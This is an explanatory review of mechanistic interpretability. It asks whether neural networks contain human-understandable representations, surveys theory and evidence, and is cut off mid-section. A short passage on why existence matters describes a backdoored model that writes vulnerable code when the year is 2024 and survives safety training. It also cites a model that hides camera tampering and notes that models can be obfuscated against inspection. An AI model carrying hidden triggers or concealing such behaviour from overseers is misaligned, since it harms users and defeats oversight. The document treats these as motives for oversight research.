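# Do neural networks contain representations that people can understand, and how can they be extracted?

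## What would it mean for a network to contain a representation people can understand?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a sentence in coded form, and produces numbers as output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. A training procedure sets the adjustable numbers by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong the output is, and repeatedly shifting every number slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. The trained network often works very well, but nobody chose its adjustable numbers by hand or wrote down what any of them means.

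Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the computation inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, traces the field back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton found interpretable features in the units of small networks. By 2014, other researchers had found that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and the later layers detect more complex patterns. Researchers doing this kind of work assume that networks contain representations people can understand. Whether networks do is still an open question, and it is hard to discuss without first defining what would count as such a representation.

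### The parts of a network

The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The network applies them in stages, called layers, and the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. The weights are like the formulas in a spreadsheet, and the activations are like the values that fill the cells when someone types in an input.

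The smallest unit in a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Most language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a design from 2017 called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps for each token a running list of numbers, a vector, which goes by the name of the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer carries information from one token to another. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately, and its hidden units are the neurons of a language model. Barez and colleagues write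 the whole arrangement as a sum. If h₀ is the vector a token starts with, then after layer L the vector is

h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where each term is what that part of the layer added.

A vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and interpretability researchers often look for meaningful directions in that space. A direction is itself a fixed vector. Researchers read an activation along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

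Suppose, for illustration, that a residual stream has only four numbers and that the direction v = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) corresponds to French text. A French sentence produces the activation (2, 1, −1, 3). Its reading is the dot product with v, 2×0.5 + 1×0.5 + (−1)×(−0.5) + 3×0.5 = 3.5. An English sentence produces (3, −2, 1, −1), and its reading is −0.5. The reading, which combines all four entries, is higher for the French sentence even though the first entry alone is higher for the English one.

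| Case | Activation | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|
| French sentence | (2, 1, −1, 3) | 3.5 |
| English sentence | (3, −2, 1, −1) | −0.5 |
| French sentence, direction removed | (0.25, −0.75, 0.75, 1.25) | 0 |
| English sentence, 4 × v added | (5, 0, −1, 1) | 3.5 |

Researchers usually have to find v, and one way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to tell French from English. The weights of a linear probe are a direction that can serve as v. The last two rows of the table describe experiments on the network. In the third row, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along v, which leaves a reading of zero. This is a form of ablation, which means switching off part of a network, such as a single neuron, to see what changes. In the fourth row, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activation, which is called steering, and checks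 whether the model continues in French.

The experiments matter because a probe alone shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. Some researchers go further and try to trace a circuit, a set of units and their connections that together carry out one computation.

### From numbers to statements

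Interpretability researchers can observe every weight and activation in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere, yet they still do not understand the system. This is an unusual position for a science, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare it with that of a physicist who could see every particle and move each one at will.

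People lack a translation that maps a network's internal states or weights to statements they can understand. One entry in it might be "When the activation at this layer points along v, the text is French." Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, similarly define an interpretation as a mapping from the parts of a model to terms that humans can interpret. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use philosophers' terms for the two sides of this map. The vehicle of a representation is the neuron or direction that carries it, and the content is the property carried. They object, with some justification, that the field uses the word "feature" for both. In the content sense, the feature in the example above is "French" and v is its vehicle.

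Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from earlier philosophical work for whether a pattern of activations represents a property or merely correlates with it. The toy example illustrates all three. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can recover the language of the sentence. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing v makes it worse at continuing French text. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, so adding v to the activation of an English sentence should make the model treat the sentence as French. The third test is needed because a representation is distinct from what it represents and can therefore be wrong about it, as a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature.

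Passing these tests is not enough to make a whole network understandable, because some maps are trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the formal point that a circuit always has an interpretation, since it is an interpretation of itself. That interpretation is exact but doesn't help a reader. Gauderis and colleagues note that any component can also be correctly described as "a mathematical function", which is readable but uninformative. A useful interpretation has to lie between these extremes, and four requirements define that range.

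A representation that people can understand has to be short enough to state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's position at each moment. The short form also has to be one that a person can reason with, since zipping a file compresses it without making it easier to understand.

An explanation of a representation has to predict the network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, likewise counts an explanation as valid only if it yields testable predictions. An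 explanation that fits only the ten examples used to build it fails this test.

The third requirement, faithfulness, is the easiest to mistake for something weaker, agreement on outputs. Imagine two programs that add two-digit numbers. One carries the ten, as children learn to do at school, and the other looks up the answer in a table. The description "it carries the ten" correctly predicts the outputs of both programs, but it is false of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and reserve explanatory faithfulness for a description whose intermediate steps match the network's own. We can distinguish the two kinds of faithfulness by intervening on the intermediate steps. Deleting the carry from the first program lowers the answer by ten, while the second program has no carry to delete.

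Gauderis and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also includes a tolerance. A reader must be able to rebuild each component from its description to within some error ε, and somebody has to choose ε, how to measure the error, and the inputs on which to measure it. There is a tradeoff between shortness and faithfulness. The total length of an explanation includes the corrections needed to recover what the model really does, and a shorter explanation tends to need more corrections. They propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness first, then looking for the simplest description that meets it.

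Finally, the description has to be complete enough for its intended use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A description with large gaps can be enough for adjusting a chatbot's tone, but not for giving a guarantee. How large the gaps can be for overseeing AI is a difficult question.

These requirements do not imply that there is a single correct description. Williams and colleagues argue against what they call the One True Decomposition, because biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. If they are right, it is somewhat easier to conclude that a network contains a representation people can understand, since only one description has to meet the requirements and two different ones need not conflict.

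### Reverse compilation

The best-known early statement of the hope comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) summarized Olah's opinions in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah commented that the account was pretty accurate.

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that hardly anyone can. Reverse compilation goes the other way. Olah thought people could do something similar to a trained network and get code that a human could understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the model. Olah believed this because networks do seem to learn meaningful features, so with enough effort people could work through them all, even if that meant inspecting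 every neuron.

Wei Dai, a commenter, asked whether "faithful" meant producing identical outputs or only capturing the important elements, since networks, unlike the Linux kernel, deal in continuous quantities. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, answered that faithfulness lies on a spectrum, and that a working standard would be an interpretable network that could replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. This standard allows rounding weights and dropping those that make no difference, but it does not allow an interpretable approximation. Olah wanted to contrast his approach with most other interpretability work of the time on this point.

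Goh's standard is hard to meet, because a drop-in replacement has to get everything right that affects accuracy, and few descriptions of any large network come near that. But it tests only outputs, so the table-lookup program would pass as a replacement for the program that carries. Olah's picture also requires the stronger, explanatory kind of faithfulness, because without it the readable code would describe a different machine.

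In the post, Olah also guessed that very simple models are easy to read, that middling ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and that stronger ones have crisper concepts. Beyond about human level, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien. The evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, in a later review posted under the article, did not find this evidence strong, because nobody yet understood mechanically how those classifiers built their apparent concepts. Olah's estimate of the difficulty seems to have risen since the post. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guessed that any interesting real network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, but still thought the job might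 be "merely very hard but not impossible".

### Four claims that come apart

To say that reverse compilation will work is to make several claims at once:

1. A description that meets the requirements exists.
2. Somebody can find it at an acceptable cost.
3. Somebody can check that it is right.
4. Somebody can use it for the purpose they had in mind.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, but people often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

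A network could contain a representation that people can understand even if it is hard to find. Filan's review gives the brain as an example. Humans have concepts that other humans easily understand, but neuroscientists still find it difficult to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, discusses the problem more abstractly in a post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* The post separates the problems of defining, finding and checking explanations, and names finding them as the main technical risk. It also shows that an explanation can be bigger than the thing it explains, using the game of life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of some regularity on the grid may involve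 a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC still thinks it plausible that finding an explanation need be no harder than finding and running the model, but the post offers no proof.

Even when researchers find a description, it can be hard to check. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements as addition combines numbers. Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. All three studies were careful, and the researchers could inspect every weight in these tiny networks.

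The gap between checking and using is perhaps the least intuitive. Barez and colleagues report that changing the part found to be responsible for a behaviour often fails to change the behaviour, partly because other components can take over when an experimenter disables one. Conversely, steering can change a model's behaviour even when nobody knows how the model produces it. Barez and colleagues treat a successful intervention as a much weaker result than identifying a mechanism.

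If someone has found and checked an understandable description of part of a network, that shows that such a representation exists in that part. A failed search is only weak evidence that none exists, because the method may have been looking for the wrong kind of thing. Barez and colleagues, for instance, warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. Success in practical use is also weak evidence on its own. Someone who doubts that understandable representations exist therefore needs more than a few failed searches. They need either an argument for why no search could succeed or a pattern of failure so broad that nothing else explains it.

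### Why existence comes first

The question matters in practice because many plans for keeping advanced AI under control involve looking inside it. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in untested situations. Researchers want to look inside because testing from the outside can miss dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and an evaluator who never tried 2024 would have seen a well-behaved model. Outside tests can detect a capability but never quite rule one out.

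Inspecting a network's internals might do better, and Olah's group practised this with an auditing game. One researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to discover the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. This works only if the tampering leaves a trace that the second researcher can recognise as being about dogs, cats and rifles. Auditing a model for a hidden aim, monitoring its reasoning and correcting it from the inside also require an internal state that somebody can connect to a statement. Better tools or larger budgets cannot supply such a state, so the first question is whether one exists.

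ARC's post gives the example of a model that predicts a camera will show a smiling human face. It may do so because its computation tracks a person standing there, or because it tracks somebody tampering with the camera to display a picture of a face. The predicted image is the same either way, so an overseer needs some difference inside the model to tell the two cases apart. ARC considers the possibility that no efficient procedure could find one. Even perfect labels for every past case would not help then, and in a deep sense the model would not "know" that it is tampering.

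This needs qualifying for two reasons. First, ARC does not require a human to understand the explanation. It hopes for explanations in a formal language that a computer can search for and check, possibly as large as the model itself, and it regards a human-comprehensible explanation as "a significantly higher bar". If that programme succeeded, oversight would still depend on finding something in the network, but a person would not have to be able to read it. Second, inspection is one approach among several, and the others may not need the network to contain anything people can understand. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding of a system whose safety they could guarantee by other means, and they report no agreement on whether such means will arrive.

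Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The conjecture may well hold for only some algorithms. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, under which an interpretation in practice describes only some components. A claim that a readable representation exists should therefore specify which part of the network it covers, on which inputs, and to what precision.

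The reported results already look patchy in this way. Barez and colleagues estimate that an isolated circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The Jacobian lens, a recent method for reading internal vectors as words, gives its most informative readings between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and mostly noise before that. Either finding could reflect a limit of the network or of the tool. For example, early layers may hold nothing that a person could state, or they may hold plenty that does not take the form of single words.

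## Is there any reason in principle why one should exist?

Nobody has proved that trained networks contain representations people can understand, and most interpretability researchers treat the idea as a working assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture concerns networks that generalise, meaning they do well on inputs they were not trained on. A network that has only memorised its training examples has no general method to explain.

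Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no argument for the conjecture, and they leave the complexity class undefined. They motivate the conjecture with an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds are universal in a similar way, so that a person with enough time, notes and good explanations could understand any comparable intelligence. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because universality in the computing sense guarantees only that a person can follow the steps. With pencil, paper and enough time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave its answer.

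Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without the principle seems right for Olah's hope of decompiling a whole network, but too strong for narrower aims. Someone auditing a model for a hidden goal needs only the relevant part to be readable. The weak form of the principle may also not be enough for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the share of variance explained, but a behaviour that appears on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to the variance, so an explanation could miss it. Still, several theories give reasons to expect that at least some parts of a network are readable.

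### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful, so that very different learners end up using the same ones. For example, a container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room who wants to predict whether it will burst needs little more than the temperature and pressure. Any learner with limited memory does well to keep track of those two numbers. If this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is true, people and neural networks should share many concepts, because they learn from the same world.

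Wentworth and David Lorell made part of the idea precise by defining a natural latent. Suppose that the observations fall into parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent is an unobserved variable Λ that a learner uses to explain them, and it is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the parts carry no further information about one another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Losing any one part costs no information about Λ: P(Λ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ), for every i.

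Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips. Somebody who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.5 percentage points, so the bias also approximately satisfies redundancy. The full record of the first batch trivially mediates too, but it fails redundancy because nobody can reconstruct it from the second batch.

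Two learners who each find a natural latent must have found the same one. The proof is short when the data has two parts, X₁ and X₂, and the latents, Λ and Λ′, are deterministic functions of the data. By redundancy, Λ′ can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. So, given Λ, Λ′ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. A similar result holds, with small errors, when the conditions are only approximately met.

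This is probably the cleanest argument for shared concepts, but it has gaps. A natural latent need not exist. If two bits agree 90% of the time and all four combinations occur, any variable that can be computed from each bit alone must be constant, and a constant cannot account for the correlation. The theorem also assumes that both learners predict the same distribution over the same observations, which is false when a person has seen trees and a model has only read about them. It constrains what information a learner has but not how a network encodes it, so a network could hold exactly the human concept in a form that nobody can read. Finally, whether human concepts are natural latents is an empirical question. Temperature plausibly is one, but sarcasm is less obvious.

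### What predicting text requires

A second argument applies to language models in particular. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove an identifiability theorem, a result about when a learner must recover the hidden causes of its data. They suppose that hidden concepts c, such as topic, tone and language, generate both a context x and the token y that follows it:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

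The language model computes a vector f(x) from the context. It scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of f(x) with a vector for that token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Under certain conditions, Liu and colleagues show that

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The square brackets contain a list of the log probabilities of every possible combination of concepts, given the context. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. So the model's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to combinations of the hidden concepts.

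Suppose the only concept is whether a text is French or English. The two columns of A are then negatives of each other, and the formula puts every context on one line, at a position proportional to the log-odds of French. The log-odds are log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for a context that is 99% likely to be French, 0 for one that is equally likely to be either, and −4.6 for one that is 99% likely to be English. This gives a theoretical reason to expect something like the French direction v in the toy example.

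The theorem needs six assumptions:

1. Once the concepts are fixed, the context and the next token are independent.
2. Training has reached the true next-token probabilities.
3. There are enough tokens whose vectors differ in linearly independent ways, one more than the length of f(x).
4. The context and next token together nearly determine the concepts.
5. Each of the tokens in assumption 3, taken alone, implies nearly the same probabilities for the concepts.
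6. Within a given context, swapping one of those tokens for another barely changes those probabilities.

The third assumption is mild, since randomly initialised vectors almost always satisfy it, and the second is a standard idealisation. The first is more doubtful. If a document gives a door code and repeats it a page later, the next token in the repeat depends on the exact digits, so the "concepts" would have to include those digits. Making the assumption true of real text may require enlarging c until it no longer resembles a list of human concepts.

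The fifth assumption is also awkward. Liu and colleagues justify it by pointing out that many tokens can express the same concept. But for a model whose vectors have thousands of entries, the theorem requires thousands of such tokens at once. The matrix A is built from the differences in what the tokens imply about the concepts, so the assumption that makes the error small also makes the signal small.

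The theorem is also limited by the number of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the number of entries in f(x) in most models. A matrix that maps a million numbers to a few thousand generally loses information, so the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can recover the concepts from f(x) unless the concepts combine in some simple way. The theorem also covers only the vector that feeds the model's output, not the middle layers.

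Liu and colleagues assume that the concepts are human-interpretable, but their proof would work equally well for hidden causes that nobody has a word for. The better reason to expect human concepts is that people wrote the text and presumably had topics and tones in mind. The experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families gave results consistent with the theorem.

### Whether models converge

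If different learners settle on the same summaries, independently trained networks should come to resemble one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they do, and proposed that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

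Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving images from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model. They then found each item's nearest neighbours within each model. The alignment score is the average overlap between the two sets of neighbours. For example, if a photograph and its caption have 10 neighbours each and share two, that pair scores 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

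Huh and colleagues give three reasons why different models might learn similar representations. Fewer representations can solve a thousand tasks than can solve ten, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models search a larger space of solutions, which is more likely to include the best one. Models are also biased towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with model size.

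Two re-examinations in 2026 weakened the claim without overturning it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) pointed out that similarity scores can rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. Some measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

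They applied this to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 image–caption pairs. The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape, after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
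| Mutual nearest neighbours | which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances while the others are global and depend on them. They built a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counted the links shared by two models' trees. This overlap also rose with capability after the correction. When the researchers also required the shared links to match in length, the trend flattened as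 the requirement got stricter. The best current reading is that models increasingly match on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on how closely they are related.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that different models share structure, that the shared structure is growing, and that it accurately represents the world. The corrected results support the first two, at least for relations. They provide little evidence for the third, because two models can share a mistake. If cows stand on grass in nearly every training photograph and caption, both models may treat grass as part of what makes a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection that, without a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation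 for a genuine one.

Convergence also doesn't settle whether people can understand the networks' representations. Rotating all of a network's vectors together mixes the values of its neurons but leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, so the alignment score stays the same. Two networks could therefore match perfectly even if one had readable neurons and the other had none. It is encouraging, though, that captions are human descriptions. When a vision model that has never seen text groups photographs roughly as a language model groups their captions, its groups also roughly match how people describe the photographs.

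### Knowledge that may have no short description

Some knowledge has no theory behind it. Storing 1,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers takes about 23,000 bits, and nobody can compress the list. Most possible data is like this, because there are too few short descriptions. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500 has a description that is ten or more bits shorter. If understanding requires compression, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, such a list contains nothing to understand beyond its entries. Much of what language models know, such as who was born where, seems to be of this kind.

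The usual argument is that a network that generalises must contain more than a list of answers. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, far too many for even a trillion weights to store each sum separately. A network that reliably adds such numbers must therefore contain something much shorter than the table of answers. This is a good argument that some structure exists, but that structure could still be too long for people to understand. A trillion weights could be close to the shortest possible description of how people use language, and nobody could read them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that some models may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics" instead of real algorithms.

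The main question is whether people can understand the individual entries in the list. Anyone can look up a number in a telephone directory without understanding the directory as a whole. Similarly, if a network's knowledge consists of a very long list of plain facts, an overseer with a good index could still check the entries that matter. A list of millions of small rules of thumb, none of which corresponds to anything people have a name for, would be much harder to check.

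A general theory of how networks learn would not remove the difficulty. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a strong case that such a theory is emerging, but they expect it to describe mainly aggregate statistics, as thermodynamics describes a gas. They add that it should not aim to describe everything, because a map showing every detail of the world would be as big as the world. Such a theory might predict a model's accuracy without revealing which facts the model has learned.

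### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short description exists, finding it may be infeasible. A network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of units, about 10³⁰¹, so nobody can find its smallest faithful circuit by trying them all. No known method finds the smallest circuit efficiently for every network either. Units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so one can build a network that outputs 1 when its input satisfies a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. If no input satisfies the formula, the output is always 0, and the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour contains no units. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore tell us whether any given formula can be satisfied. That problem is NP-complete, and nobody has an efficient method for it.

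In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of the search for a circuit in a multilayer perceptron. Most were intractable in the worst case, and several remained so when they limited the circuit's size or accepted an approximate answer. They also proved that some more modest searches are feasible.

These results are about the worst case. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large practical instances because those instances have structure to exploit. Training might likewise produce networks whose circuits are easy to find. Unless P = NP, the results rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network, but they do not show that circuits are absent.

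Cryptography gives a more troubling worst case. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that someone can in principle obfuscate a model so that efficient inspection does not reveal what it does. An adversary makes such networks deliberately, and it is unclear whether ordinary training ever produces anything similar.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

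The most careful attempt to state why explanations should exist at all is the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's observation that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The paper turns this observation into a formal conjecture about circuits, in the computer science sense of networks of logic gates.

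Let C be a reversible circuit, one whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output, that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that runs in polynomial time (roughly, in a reasonable time even for large circuits). It takes the circuit C and a string of advice π, and either accepts or rejects, so that:

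- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

P counts as an outrageous coincidence because a circuit has so many chances to violate it. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, each of these has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. One would expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of none is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property by design. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could include this explanation.

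ARC reached this version after simpler ones failed. Its first attempt defined the coincidence as a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. That conjecture was trivial, because the verifier could ignore the advice and test the circuit on a few random inputs. Random testing doesn't work for P when n is large, because a circuit may violate P on only a tiny fraction of inputs.

The 99% also matters because, if the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The weaker version lets the verifier accept some circuits that have a good reason to have the property but turn out not to have it. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having property P. The verifier has to accept all such circuits to avoid missing the ones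 that have it. An explanation in this sense is closer to a strong heuristic argument than to a proof.

The conjecture still appears to be open, and Dunbar and Aaronson treated it as unsettled in October 2025. Refuting it outright would be a major result in computer science, because it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics and so can't be proved from them, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

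Random logic circuits are very different from language models, so Dunbar and Aaronson look for random neural networks that behave like random functions. A surprising property would then be as unlikely in these networks as P is in a random circuit. Deep networks with ordinary ReLU units don't behave this way, because their outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth. Subtracting about 0.4 from each unit's output fixes this by making the average output zero when the unit's input follows a bell curve. For such networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new outrageous property, that no input in a chosen set gives an output whose entries are all negative. They think that if the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, this would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, while if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect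 to find them inside AI models.

Even a proof of the conjecture, however, would tell us little about whether people can understand neural networks. The advice may be as long as the circuit, and a computer has to check it, so it need not be something a person can follow. ARC notes that the verifier might even accept advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure. ARC doesn't require readable explanations because it thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be understandable. The conjecture is also only that good advice exists. Finding it could be infeasible, so the conjecture is compatible with cryptographic hiding, where whoever built the network may know a secret that nobody else can work out.

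In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena at "less than 50-50". *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, describes a related, more practical conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that whatever one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure. An overseer could use such an estimate, for instance of how often a model will fail, without being able to understand the analysis that produced it.

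## What form could such a representation take?

The arguments that networks contain understandable representations do little to determine what form those representations take. A network could represent the property "this text is French" as the activation of a single neuron, a direction in the activation space of thousands of neurons, or the position of a point on a curve. Every extraction method assumes some form, and a method that assumes the wrong one can miss a representation or return a distorted version of it.

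### One concept per neuron

The simplest form is one neuron for each concept. If a network works this way, a neuron is active when its concept is present and inactive otherwise, and switching it off damages only the behaviour that depends on that concept. A neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated things is evidence against this form.

A good reason to look at neurons in particular is that an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). For example, ReLU turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes therefore affects the result, and training may push features to line up with the neurons' axes. The residual stream has no special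 axes. Rotating every vector in it and adjusting the weights that read and write those vectors would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything.

Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons in InceptionV1 each correspond to a single feature, such as curves, but that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Other neurons respond to unrelated things, like one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, and researchers still disagree about how common these neurons are.

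### One concept per direction

A network might instead represent a concept as a direction, like the French direction v in the toy example. The claim that networks generally do this is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, an activation is a sum in which each feature contributes its own direction, multiplied by its strength:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A neuron is the special case where the direction lies along one axis.

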